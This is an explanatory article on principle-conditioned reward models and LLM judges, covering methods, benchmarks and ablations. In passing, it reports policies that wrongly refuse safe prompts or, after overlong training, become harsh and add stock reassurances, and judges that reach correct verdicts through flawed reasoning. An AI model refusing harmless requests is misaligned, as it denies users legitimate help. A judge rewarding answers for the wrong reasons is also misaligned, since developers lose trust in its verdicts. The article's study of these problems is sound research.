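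In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) try to handle new preferences without retraining the reward model. They train one transformer on comparisons from many people with different preferences. To adapt it to someone new, they put a few of that person's comparisons in the input along with a new pair, and the model predicts which answer the person would choose. Sixteen example comparisons would cost about $21 at $1.30 each.

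Giving the model only the pairs and their labels works poorly for people unlike those in the training data. Suppose a label is +1 if the person picks the first answer and −1 if they pick the second. In the Bradley-Terry model, if the first answer scores $g$ higher than the second, the average label is $\tanh(g/2)$, which levels off as $g$ grows. Sun and colleagues analyse a simple transformer that averages the labelled examples and applies a fixed linear rule learned in training. Because the average label levels off, a rule that suits the people in the training data will misestimate the preferences of someone who feels more or less strongly, however many examples that person provides.

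Response times can correct this. Sun and colleagues use a standard model of decision-making in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when the gap is larger. The average time is then $\tanh(g/2)/(2g)$, and dividing the average label by it gives exactly $2g$:

| Score gap | Average label | Average time (model units) | Label divided by time |
|---|---|---|---|
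| 1 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 8 |

The last column doubles whenever the gap does, so a linear rule can use it for anyone.

Sun and colleagues prove only that this simplified transformer cannot adapt from binary labels alone, though they describe such adaptation as fundamentally impossible. Binary labels do contain information about score gaps, since ordinary Bradley-Terry training recovers those gaps when it has enough labels.

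GPT-2, a larger model, had the same problem in practice, though. On simulated data, it predicted 92.5% of choices by familiar kinds of people but only 69.4% by a new kind. With response times, the figures were 90.5% and 87.5%. In an experiment where 42 people chose between foods, 16 examples from new participants gave an accuracy of 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. Neither test involved comparing a language model's answers, where reading time would make response times less informative.

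*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar weakness in language models. Reward models given example pairs in their input largely fail to use the information about which answer won. The paper's remedy is to train a small set of temporary weights on the examples before scoring. Each new preference then requires some training, though far less than a new reward model needs.

A small set of examples can also be ambiguous. If a developer wants shorter answers and supplies 16 comparisons won by the shorter answer, the winning answers may also be plainer or less cautious. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) warns that examples may implicitly contain conflicting goals. The developer can add comparisons that separate brevity from caution, but only after noticing that the model might confuse them.

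## How does a principle-conditioned judge work?

A principle-conditioned judge is a model that receives a written principle along with the prompt and the answers, and scores the answers by that principle. An example is "prefer shorter answers, as long as they are correct and no less careful". A developer can state what they want in a sentence like this, whereas a handful of example comparisons can leave it unclear. To change what the judge rewards, the developer edits the sentence.

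### The criterion becomes an input

An ordinary reward model's criterion for a good answer lies in its weights, so its score $r_\phi(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt and the answer. A principle-conditioned judge computes

$$r_\phi(p,x,y),$$

where $p$ is the text of the principle.

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. One answer says in a single sentence that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. The other adds three correct paragraphs about wavelengths, sunsets and why the sky isn't violet. Now take two principles:

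- Correctness comes first. Among correct answers, prefer the shortest.
- Correctness comes first. Among correct answers, prefer the one that explains the most.

The judge should rank the short answer higher under the first principle and the long answer higher under the second. An ordinary reward model has only one ranking to offer, and if half of its training labels follow each principle, they cancel out. With a score gap of $g$, its average loss is

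$$\tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(g)-\log\sigma(-g)\big].$$

This loss is lowest at $g=0$, where it is 0.693 and the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A judge given the principle can learn a gap of 2 in favour of the short answer under one principle and a gap of 2 in favour of the long answer under the other, which cuts the loss to 0.127.

Putting the principle in the input doesn't guarantee that it affects the score. If the better-written answer usually wins regardless of the principle, a model can predict most labels without using the principle. The training data therefore needs many cases in which a different principle would have changed the winner.

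### From labelling by principle to scoring by principle

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used 16 written principles about avoiding harm, but only to produce training data. First, a language model criticised and rewrote its own answers to provocative prompts, following a randomly chosen principle each time, and Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. That model then wrote pairs of answers. A second language model answered a multiple-choice question about which answer in each pair was better according to a randomly chosen principle, and the probabilities it gave to options A and B became the label.

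This produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. The team combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained an ordinary reward model on both sets. The reward model's input did not include the principles. It learned a blend of all 16 from the labels and applied that blend to every answer, so changing a principle meant relabelling the harmlessness pairs and training a new reward model, although no person had to do the labelling.

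The team revised its principles after policies that trained for too long became harsh or added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers. New wording that discouraged overreaction seemed to help, judging by samples of the answers.

When the labelling model reasoned in writing first, it usually gave one option a probability close to 100%. To match a label of 99%, a Bradley-Terry reward model needs a score gap of $\log(0.99/0.01)=4.6$ between the two responses. The team limited these labels to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at 0.41. The resulting policies gave less extreme answers.

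*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the principles to the reward model itself. The model has the usual design and differs only in its input, which adds a list of judging principles after the prompt and the answer.

To build the training data, the researchers had a fine-tuned language model write two answers, A and B, to each of about 9,800 prompts. The same model then compared the answers under each principle on a list. Its preference under a principle was the log-probability of choosing A minus that of choosing B, averaged over both orders of presentation. The researchers also wrote a negative version of every principle. For each training example, they drew a few principles at random, negated some of them, and used the principle with the largest gap between the two log-probabilities to pick the winner.

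The paper works through an example with three principles:

| Principle | Score of A | Score of B | Gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethical (negated) | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Answer B is more ethical by 2 points, so the negated principle scores A 2 points higher, and A wins. Without the negation, B would have won, even though A is more concise and more specific. The winner depends on which principles are in the list, so the reward model can't fit the data without using them.

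The scheme has two weaknesses. The largest gap always determines the preference, so the model gets no practice applying a stated order of priority, such as accuracy before brevity. Also, some negative principles aren't the opposites of their positive versions. The negative version of "Concise" asks for an answer that avoids addressing the question, so the model doesn't learn from it when to prefer a long, correct answer to a short one.

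During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model three randomly chosen principles for each prompt. They weighted the selection so that some principles appeared more often with the prompts where those principles mattered most, such as the ethical principle with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They could also add principles partway through training to correct unwanted behavior in the policy.

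The reward also depended on factors other than the principles. The team first trained the reward model on 160,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF and another 160,000 preference pairs from SHP, though the paper reports zero preference annotations for its final model. The team also added a bonus for length, worth 2.5 points for a 512-token answer to a general question. The bonus applied even when one of the chosen principles was to be brief.

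### Training a judge on ranked lists

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen3-8B to judge answers against a written principle. The model first reasons in writing about how the principle applies, then scores and ranks a whole list of answers at once.

The 200 principles, all written by hand, cover five aspects of an answer: content, structure, tone, logic and style. One is to favour clear language without jargon, for example, and another is to favour an encouraging tone. Training used 150 of the principles, and the other 50 were kept for a benchmark.

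They then paired principles with prompts from an earlier Skywork dataset. For each pairing, ten language models were told to follow the principle in their answers, and they did so with varying success. Four AI judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored every answer from 1 to 5 and ranked the answers to each pairing.

An algorithm merges the four judges' rankings. In each ranking, it looks for the longest sequence of answers, skipping some if necessary, in which enough judges (for example, three of the four) rate each answer at least as high as the next. The longest sequence found in any of the four rankings becomes the core of the consensus.

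The published pseudocode then adds the remaining answers to the end of the ranking and copies all the marks from the judge whose ranking supplied the core. A disputed answer can therefore be ranked last but keep a mark of 4, which makes some labels inconsistent.

The result was about 4,000 ranked lists, or 173,000 preference pairs, since a list of ten answers contains 45 pairs. People checked the benchmark's rankings but not the training lists.

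Unlike SALMON's reward model, the judge wasn't trained to rank the same answers under opposing principles, because each pairing of a principle and a prompt had its own answers. Models that follow instructions well also tend to write better answers, so general quality probably predicts many of the labels. A version of the judge trained and tested without principles still ordered 67% of the benchmark's pairs correctly, compared with 82% for the full version.

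The judge learns through GRPO, and here it is the policy. It reads a principle, a prompt and a list of answers, and writes 20 separate evaluations of the list. The training code compares each evaluation with the consensus and computes the reward

$$R = 0.15\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.85\,R_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

The format reward has five parts:

- The evaluation contains substantial reasoning in the designated place.
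- The results are valid JSON, a standard data format that software can read.
- They include both scores and a ranking.
- They cover all or most of the answers.
- The scores agree with the ranking.

The accuracy reward has four:

- a penalty for each pair of answers in the wrong order, which grows with the gap between their consensus marks
- a comparison of the average and spread of the scores with those of the consensus
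- partial credit for scores close to the consensus marks
- agreement on the overall order and on which answers are best.

The weighted penalty distinguishes serious mistakes from minor ones. Suppose three answers have consensus marks of 5, 2 and 1. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, falls from 1 to 0.33 whether the judge swaps the first two answers or the last two. The weighted penalty is larger for the first swap because that swap reverses a gap of 3 marks instead of 1.

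In a sample evaluation from the paper, the judge applies an unusual principle, that answers should tease gently, to a user's request for a strategy for stealing a PlayStation. It gives 5 to a joking answer that discourages theft, 4 to one that suggests legal alternatives with some humour, 2 to one that starts playfully and then lists tools for the job, and 1 to a humourless refusal. But it ranks the refusal above the answer that lists tools, which contradicts its scores. A team that uses this judge to train a policy has to decide whether to rely on the scores or the ranking.

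The judge's standing instructions also require it to put the developer's principle above general preferences but not to endorse harmful content, so the principle is never the only standard.

Training inputs could contain at most 2,048 tokens, including the principle, the prompt and every answer. Ten answers could average only about 200 tokens each, so the judge got little training in comparing many long answers.

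### Yes-or-no principles from human feedback

RewardAnything's labels come entirely from AI judges, whereas *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took both its principles and its labels from people. It started with 40,821 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer3 project. Up to three annotators had written a paragraph of feedback on each answer.

A language model read each piece of feedback and listed the qualities it mentioned. For each quality, the model quoted the supporting passage and recorded whether the answer had that quality (yes, no or partially). For instance, if an annotator wrote that some code fixed the bug but needed inline comments, the model could record a yes for solving the problem and a no for including comments.

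The researchers then removed principles whose quotations didn't match the feedback, the overly general principle of "helpfulness", and every judgment of "partially". The strictest filter kept a principle only if each of the other annotators had mentioned something very similar about the same answer. The filters left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles, and merging those that expressed the same point reduced them to 33,000. When three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted principles against the feedback, the majority agreed with 89% of them.

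The reward model receives a prompt, one answer and one principle, and learns to predict "Yes" or "No". Its score is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}).$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1, the score is 2.2. If both probabilities are 0.5, the score is 0. A positive score means the answer probably satisfies the principle, so the score has a meaningful zero point, unlike a Bradley-Terry score.

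Wang and colleagues trained two versions of the judge. One outputs a single token and takes less than a tenth of a second per task. The other writes out its reasoning before it answers and takes more than ten seconds.

These principles are much less detailed than the two about the blue sky. More than half are single words, such as "clarity". A yes-or-no question about one quality can't rank accuracy above brevity, so a developer who wants that ranking would have to score the two qualities separately and write a rule for combining the scores.

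The score also measures how sure the model is that an answer is concise, not how concise the answer is. Answers of 20 and 60 words might both get a near-certain "Yes", and the difference between their scores would then mean little.

### When the judge writes its own criteria

Some judges write their own criteria. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27B model that reads a prompt and its answers, writes principles suited to them, critiques each answer against those principles, and scores each one from 1 to 10.

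The developers first fine-tuned the judge on sampled judgements that agreed with existing preference labels, leaving out cases that the model already got right every time. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 when it gave the labelled best answer the highest mark and −1 when it didn't.

This training favours whichever principles lead to the labellers' choice, so the judging standard is again stored in the judge's weights. The principles help the judge organise its reasoning and give people something to inspect, but a developer can't change the standard by editing them. They also make repeated judgements more useful, because the judge writes different principles each time. Adding up the marks from eight runs gives totals from 8 to 80, which separates answers that would tie on a single run.

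The benefit of principles a model writes for itself depends on their quality. In a preliminary test on difficult chat comparisons, Gemma-2-27B chose the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with its own. GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with its own.

Both models improved with a filtered set of principles, to 68.0% and 77.8%. But the filter used the known correct verdicts, keeping only principles that had already led GPT-4o to them. The results therefore show how much good principles might help, but not how well a judge would do without access to the correct verdicts.

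A rubric is more specific than a principle because it lists what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain. A rubric for a question about a minor burn might require the answer to recommend cool running water, warn against ice, and explain when to see a doctor. A judge can check these points more easily than it can check whether medical advice is helpful in general. But every prompt needs its own rubric, and a new policy on tone could mean changing thousands of them.

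Language models can write the rubrics, but rubrics from weak models may make judging less accurate. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B picked the best of four answers 55.8% of the time without a rubric and 46.1% of the time with rubrics it had written. Most of the drop came from safety prompts, where its accuracy fell from 71.3% to 33.6%. But the rubrics raised its accuracy on precise instruction following from 26.7% to 32.2%.

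In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine general principles with specific criteria. They argue that fixed rubrics can't anticipate which differences between two open-ended answers will matter. They also object to scoring each answer separately by adding up marks, because the marks have to stay comparable across prompts and criteria.

Their system uses an ordinary language model as the judge, with no special training. A document called a meta-rubric tells the judge how to write criteria, which ones to prioritise, and which failures are unacceptable. For each pair of answers, the judge lists the main differences, writes criteria about them with weights $w_k$, and compares the answers on each criterion with a verdict $v_k$ from −2 to 2. Ordinary code then computes the overall preference:

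$$s=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 5 and detail a weight of 3. If the first answer is slightly less accurate ($v=-1$) but much more detailed ($v=2$), its score is $(-5+6)/8=0.125$, and it wins. A weighted average lets a large advantage on a minor criterion outweigh a small failure on the main one. A developer who wants to prevent this needs a separate rule. Jia and colleagues allow for automatic checks, such as correctness tests or length limits, that can rule an answer out.

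An automatic search improves the general part of the meta-rubric. A language model proposes edits, and the search keeps the versions that agree best with about 2,000 human-labelled comparisons. For particular fields, such as creative writing, people study the judge's mistakes and revise the text themselves. The system still needs some human labels, but it uses them to test a document instead of training a reward model. If the labellers tend to favour long answers, that bias can end up in the document, where a person at least has a chance of spotting it.

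Two other papers from late 2026 extend the idea. The judge in *AdaPRA* (2026) assesses the work of data-science agents over many steps and can revise the rubrics it receives. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains the answering model itself to follow unfamiliar principles in its prompt. A developer could then change the model's behaviour without another round of reinforcement learning, but every request would have to include the principles.

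### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Judges that explain themselves can still pick the right answer for the wrong reason, as the *R-Align* experiments showed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this problem even in strong commercial models. On HelpSteer3 comparisons, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique. In one example, a judge called two answers about the French Revolution equally accurate and chose the better-structured one. The human annotator had chosen the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

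These percentages may be somewhat high, because a critique counted as flawed if it didn't resemble the human one, and two people can have different good reasons for the same choice. But a comparison of two answers has only two possible verdicts, so a judge can pick the right one by luck, and training that checks only the verdict rewards flawed reasoning whenever that happens.

RewardAnything ranks lists of answers, so a model is much less likely to guess the right order by chance: ten answers can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. Its format reward encourages substantial reasoning, but no part of the reward compares that reasoning with a correct explanation.

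The paper's remedy is to give the judge an extra reward during training when the main points of its critique match those of a human critique. Human critiques are expensive, so a second model learns to predict this reward where no human critique exists.

A developer can also test a judge by keeping the answers the same and changing the principle. If the judge ranks the long answer about the sky first under both principles, it isn't following them, even if its explanations sound convincing.

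### How to write a principle

Yu and colleagues tested how the wording of a principle affects their judge. They used the hard comparisons from RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a short, correct answer competes with a longer, better-formatted one that is wrong. The benchmark counts the correct answer as the winner. They tried principles that set different priorities between length and accuracy, and others that differed in how much guidance they gave:

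| What the principle says | Which answer it favours |
|---|---|
| Only length matters | Long and wrong |
| Length first, then accuracy | Long and wrong |
| Both matter equally, and short answers are worst | Unclear |
| Accuracy first, then length | Short and correct |
| Only accuracy matters | Short and correct |
| "Good responses are preferred" | Left to the judge |
| "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" | Unclear |
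| Accuracy first, then detail, then format; a correct short answer beats a wrong detailed one | Short and correct |

The judge did best when the principle made the priorities clear. It chose the correct answer 82.5% of the time when told to consider only accuracy, and 81.6% when told to put accuracy before length. It did notably worse when told to weigh the two equally. Of the three levels of guidance, explicit rules worked best, followed by the vague instruction and then the bare list of goals.

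The bare list probably fails because it names two goals without ranking them. In these comparisons, one answer is accurate and the other is detailed, so each meets one goal. With the vague instruction, the judge relies on its general sense of quality, which presumably favours correct answers.

Some of the apparent errors may come from following the principle correctly. The principle that weighs length and accuracy equally also ranks short answers as the worst, so a judge applying it could reasonably choose the long, wrong answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much damage an ambiguous principle can do than of a weakness in the judge. It covers only one judge and one kind of conflict, and Yu and colleagues didn't study how small changes in wording affect the results.

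For a team that wants shorter answers, the principle "Answers should be correct, helpful and short" has the same flaw as the bare list because it doesn't rank the three qualities. A better version is: "An answer with a serious factual error ranks below any answer without one. Among the rest, prefer the answer that covers everything the user asked. If both do, prefer the shorter one. Ignore formatting."

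Six goals can conflict in 15 pairs, and a single order of priority settles all of these conflicts. But a strict order can be too rigid, because a trivial difference on the first goal outweighs a huge difference on the second. This is why the example is limited to "serious" factual errors. A principle that covers medical questions should also define what counts as serious.

Sun and colleagues found that their principles were more useful for some types of problem than others, and warn that conflicting principles can produce unexpected results. A team may therefore need one principle for casual conversation and another for maths, where shortening an answer can remove a necessary step.

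Before training a policy, the team can write a few dozen comparisons in which the goals conflict and mark which answer should win. If the judge gets one wrong, its written reasoning may show which phrase in the principle led to the error. The team can then reword the principle and rerun the test in minutes.

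## How well do these judges follow principles they have not seen?

Editing a principle saves a team from retraining only if the judge can follow principles it was not trained on. The main test of this is RABench, which Yu and colleagues built alongside RewardAnything. Their 8B judge did about as well on it as GPT-4.1, a strong general model. Results from other teams' tests are less encouraging, especially when a principle conflicts with the judge's usual preferences.

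### RABench

RABench uses the 50 hand-written principles that Yu and colleagues kept out of training. Its prompts come from RewardBench, an older benchmark that covers chat, maths, code and safety. The team discarded RewardBench's answers and labels because they reflect general helpfulness. Ten language models answered each prompt while trying to follow the given principle. The answers were then scored and ranked by the same four AI judges that labelled the training data.

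Two people checked every merged ranking, and the team kept only those that both accepted. This left 1,002 rankings, which averaged eight or nine answers each and gave 31,806 preference pairs.

| Judge | Pairs in the right order | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 0.65 |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, RewardAnything's base model | 71.3% | 0.53 |
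| FsfairX, an ordinary reward model | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| GRM, an ordinary reward model | 64.8% | 0.30 |
| Skywork, an ordinary reward model | 63.0% | 0.26 |

Guessing would score 50%. RewardAnything did about equally well on all five kinds of principle, from 81.1% on structure to 84.2% on content.

The accuracy and tau columns are inconsistent for Qwen3-8B and Gemini. On a list without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$. This holds for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and the ordinary reward models, but Qwen3-8B's tau implies 76.5%, not 71.3%, and Gemini's implies 80%, not 72.8%. Both models reason at length before answering, so the 2,048-token cap that Yu and colleagues set on outputs probably cut off some evaluations before the verdict. The accuracy column probably counts those as wrong, while tau leaves them out.

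If so, training improved the judge's ordering of answers by about 6 points, and the rest of its 10.6-point gain came from reliably finishing in the required format. The formatting gain is useful, because an output that can't be parsed gives no reward, but it doesn't reflect a better understanding of principles.

### What the labels can and can't establish

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 are three of the four judges whose consensus defines the right answer, so each model's score partly measures agreement with itself. RewardAnything learned from 4,000 lists that the same four judges labeled in much the same way, so it was trained to predict their judgments. If all four judges misread a principle in the same way, a model that makes the same mistake scores higher than one that doesn't.

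The human check reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The two checkers agreed with each other on 89% of rankings, with a kappa of 0.57. Those figures imply 74% agreement by chance, because both checkers accepted most rankings. If they accepted at similar rates, each approved about 85% of the rankings and the team discarded roughly a fifth. The checkers also judged finished rankings instead of making their own, and a person who accepts a ranking of nine answers hasn't verified all 36 pairs in it.

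The held-out principles are new only in a narrow sense. The same people wrote all 200 principles and sorted them into the same five categories, so a judge tested on a held-out principle about tone has already trained on similar ones. It may not have trained on anything like a company's rule on when to refuse a legal question.

General quality also goes a long way on RABench. FsfairX learned a single fixed standard, and it still ordered 71.4% of pairs correctly.

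GPT-4.1 did equally well with no special training, so the practical benefit of RewardAnything is that it is small enough to run cheaply. How much that is worth depends on how good general models are. They have improved a great deal since these tests in early 2025, so the table above is best treated as a record of 2025 models. *AdaPRA*, from October 2026, still cites RABench as the test of whether reward models generalise to novel principles.

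### What the ablations show

Yu and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time and measured RABench accuracy again:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.9% |
| No reward for correct format | 78.5% |
| Reward only for exact matches | 78.2% |
| No written reasoning when judging | 73.9% |
| Training on pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| No principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
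| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

Removing the principles lowered the judge's score by 14.5 points, to below that of the base model, which had no training but was given them. On coding prompts, the judge's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 57.5%, not far above chance. This is fairly strong evidence that the full judge uses the text of the principle and doesn't just recognise good answers.

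The result for pairs is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues argue that lists give the model finer distinctions to learn from, but RABench consists of lists, so a model trained only on pairs may have lost points because the format was unfamiliar.

Supervised fine-tuning hurt the model most, leaving it 9 points below where it started. Yu and colleagues conclude that it leads the model to memorise its training data, while GRPO helps it generalise. Another possible explanation is that the consensus labels contain only scores and a ranking, so a model that imitates them may simply learn to skip written reasoning. Removing the reasoning alone lowered the GRPO-trained judge's score by 8 points. The yes-or-no judge in RLBFF also learned by supervised training and follows principles reasonably well, so the 62.3% shouldn't be used to judge supervised training in general.

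### RM-Bench and a disputed average

RM-Bench tests one preference, for correct answers over wrong ones, across answers that vary in length and formatting. Yu and colleagues gave every judge a principle that put accuracy ahead of style and length. They report that RewardAnything scored 86.4% and the best rival, a 32B reasoning judge called RM-R1, scored 83.9%.

That lead comes from a calculation error. RM-Bench's overall score is the plain average of four domains, and RewardAnything's domain scores of 76.7, 90.3, 75.2 and 90.2 average 83.1%. Wang and colleagues, the NVIDIA team behind RLBFF, showed that the 86.4% comes from weighting the domains by their number of examples. Almost three quarters of the examples are maths or safety, RewardAnything's two strongest domains. RM-R1's 83.9% is a plain average, so RewardAnything is slightly behind it, though with a quarter of the parameters.

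On the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is longer and better formatted, RewardAnything keeps its lead after the correction, with 81.5% against 76.7%, while the Skywork reward model scores 52.6%. A stated principle therefore seems to counter the bias towards length and formatting. But nearly every judge has seen "prefer the correct answer" in some form, so RM-Bench provides little evidence of how well judges follow unfamiliar principles.

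### A comparison on the same data

Wang and colleagues tested more cleanly whether training on principles helps. They trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and their fast yes-or-no judge from the same 70B Llama model, using the same prompts and answers.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| Yes-or-no judge, principle chosen for each category | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
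| Yes-or-no judge, always "accuracy of information" | 81.9% | 70.9% | not reported |
| Reasoning version, built on Qwen3-32B | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 83.1% | 62.6% | 73.5% |

Giving the judge principles appears to raise its score by 5 points on RM-Bench and by 7 on JudgeBench, which consists of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. However, the choice of principle gave the judge some help. On RM-Bench's safety prompts, the principle was "safety compliance" when the right response was to refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" when it was to answer, whereas in real use nobody sorts the prompts in advance.

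The principle for JudgeBench's reasoning puzzles was "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection to logic. The judge got 74.5% of the puzzles right with that principle and 69.4% with "accuracy of information". The gap is only about five puzzles, but it suggests that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the judge is applying what the principle says.

When the judge uses the single accuracy principle throughout, it beats Bradley-Terry by 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench. The human effort behind the two is also not quite equal, because the principles came from paragraphs of written feedback and the Bradley-Terry labels came from choices between answers.

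PrincipleBench, which Wang and colleagues made for this study, has the advantage of human labels. Three annotators had judged answers on seven qualities, such as clarity, relevance and freedom from repetition. Each of the 487 pairs contains one answer that all three said had a given quality and one that all three said lacked it.

The pairs barely test whether a judge follows a principle. The Bradley-Terry model is not given the principle, yet it still gets 89.5% of the pairs right, about ten pairs fewer than the judge that is given it. An answer that repeats itself or misses the question is usually worse overall, so a model can pick the winner without being given the principle. A harder benchmark would use pairs in which the clearer answer is worse in other ways.

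RewardAnything's low scores in the table are partly due to a stricter scoring rule. It compares answers side by side, so Wang and colleagues counted its choice as correct only if it picked the right answer in both orders. On JudgeBench it was right 77.1% of the time when the correct answer came first, 65.1% when it came second, and 62.6% in both orders. Its choice depended on the order in about 17% of pairs, and in most of those it favoured whichever answer came first.

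The reasoning judges did worse than the one-token judges on PrincipleBench, even though reasoning helped on the other two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason about maths and code keep checking for correctness even when the principle is about something else.

### Principles that go against a judge's habits

The tests of wording by Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence that a judge can drop such a habit. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, RewardAnything's accuracy fell from 82.5% under the accuracy-only principle to 20.5% under the length-only one. The answers were the same, so changing the principle reversed at least 62% of the verdicts.

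The other comparisons fit this pattern. Under the length principle, the judge chose the correct answer 82.6% of the time when that answer was more elaborate, and 50.4% of the time when both answers had the same style. The judge followed the length principle despite a strong tendency to prefer correct answers. Length is about the easiest quality for a model to detect, so the judge might do worse with a principle about tact.

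*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, followed its criteria much less reliably. The study used 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, each with a criterion written by clinicians. Another model then reversed the meaning of each criterion, so the judge should have reversed its verdict on the unchanged answer. It did so for 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% of answers from another.

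These figures probably exaggerate the problem. In a companion test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and replaced an answer meant to satisfy it with one meant to violate it. The judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs, so it was poor at the task even without an unusual criterion. A small model, Mistral-7B, also wrote the reversed criteria and the test answers, and some of them may not have been true opposites. The study is a good reason not to use an untrained 7B model from 2024 as a judge, but it doesn't show how a current one would behave.

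Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested a milder reversal on newer models. They kept the criteria and reversed only the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. A judge that follows the scale should reach the same verdict but give a different number. They also ran each judge twice on the normal scale to account for ordinary inconsistency.

On a set of summaries, the open model Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time but matched it only 80.8% of the time after the reversal. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 fell from 86.2% to 81.9%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal lowered agreement by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of 35 cases. Bigger models weren't reliably better, since a 122B Qwen model lost more agreement than a 27B one on four of the five benchmarks.

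The measure counts a shift of one mark as a disagreement, so many of these changes are small. They also concern how the scale is numbered rather than the values being judged. Still, anyone writing a scoring instruction can easily fix this by letting higher numbers mean better answers. If the extra cost is acceptable, a team can also score each answer on both scales and average the results. Kim and colleagues found that this didn't reduce agreement with human judgements.

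A principle can also require a judge to decline to choose between answers, which is difficult for judges. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) scored answers on five yes-or-no criteria and gave judges an explicit rule for comparing them. An answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the results are identical, the answers tie. If each answer is better on at least one criterion, the judge must decline to choose.

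Six open-weight judges, running without reasoning, handled every clear win and every tie correctly. But in the 1,345 cases where criteria conflicted, they still named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the judge, often by counting which answer met more criteria. Developers therefore can't assume that a gap in a principle will produce a neutral score. The judge may rank the answers anyway, and the policy then learns that ranking.

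*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion depends on which other criteria it scores in the same call, even when the answer is the same. A team that adds a sentence about tone to its principles should therefore also retest how the judge scores accuracy.

Judges are more dependable when a requirement leaves little to interpret. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) combines hard rules with principles that a judge scores out of 100, and its judge was more accurate on pairs that the rules decided. On the principles, preferred answers averaged 16 to 19 points more than rejected ones, but 19% to 28% of the scores for rejected answers were still 80 or higher, depending on the training of the model that wrote the rubrics. It is better to turn part of a principle into a rule, such as a word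 limit, where possible.

### Training a policy under a new principle

None of these tests involves training a policy, and benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to how well that training will work. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with RewardAnything as the only source of reward. They used no preference labels for this task and didn't retrain the judge.

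The principle was more complicated than most of the 200 in their collection. It put safety first but discouraged refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. After safety, it gave equal weight to warmth, suitable humour and real help, and it ranked content and tone above presentation. For comparison, they trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B in the same way with a Skywork reward model, which they picked for its strong results on RM-Bench's safety prompts.

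XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts. The policy trained with RewardAnything wrongly refused slightly fewer of the safe prompts than either the original model or the Skywork-trained one. It still refused most unsafe prompts, and more of its refusals offered sympathy or an alternative. On MT-Bench, GPT-4.1 clearly preferred its answers to those of both other models.

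In the paper's example, a user asks how to slash an ex-partner's tyres. The Skywork-trained policy refuses and lists the legal consequences. The RewardAnything-trained policy also acknowledges the user's anger, recommends professional support, and closes with encouragement and a seedling emoji. This response is close to what the principle describes, but it has no humour. The encouragement also resembles the stock reassurances that Anthropic had to discourage when it revised its own principles. One example isn't enough to tell whether the policy adds such encouragement to every response.

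The experiment shows that a principle-conditioned judge can steer a policy roughly as intended without new labels. It doesn't show how reliably this works, because it covers only one principle and one policy. A slight improvement on XSTest may also be due to chance, since one percentage point on the safe prompts is two or three answers. And GPT-4.1, which judged the MT-Bench answers, had helped to label RewardAnything's training data, so the policy may have learned to write answers that GPT-4.1 in particular rates highly.

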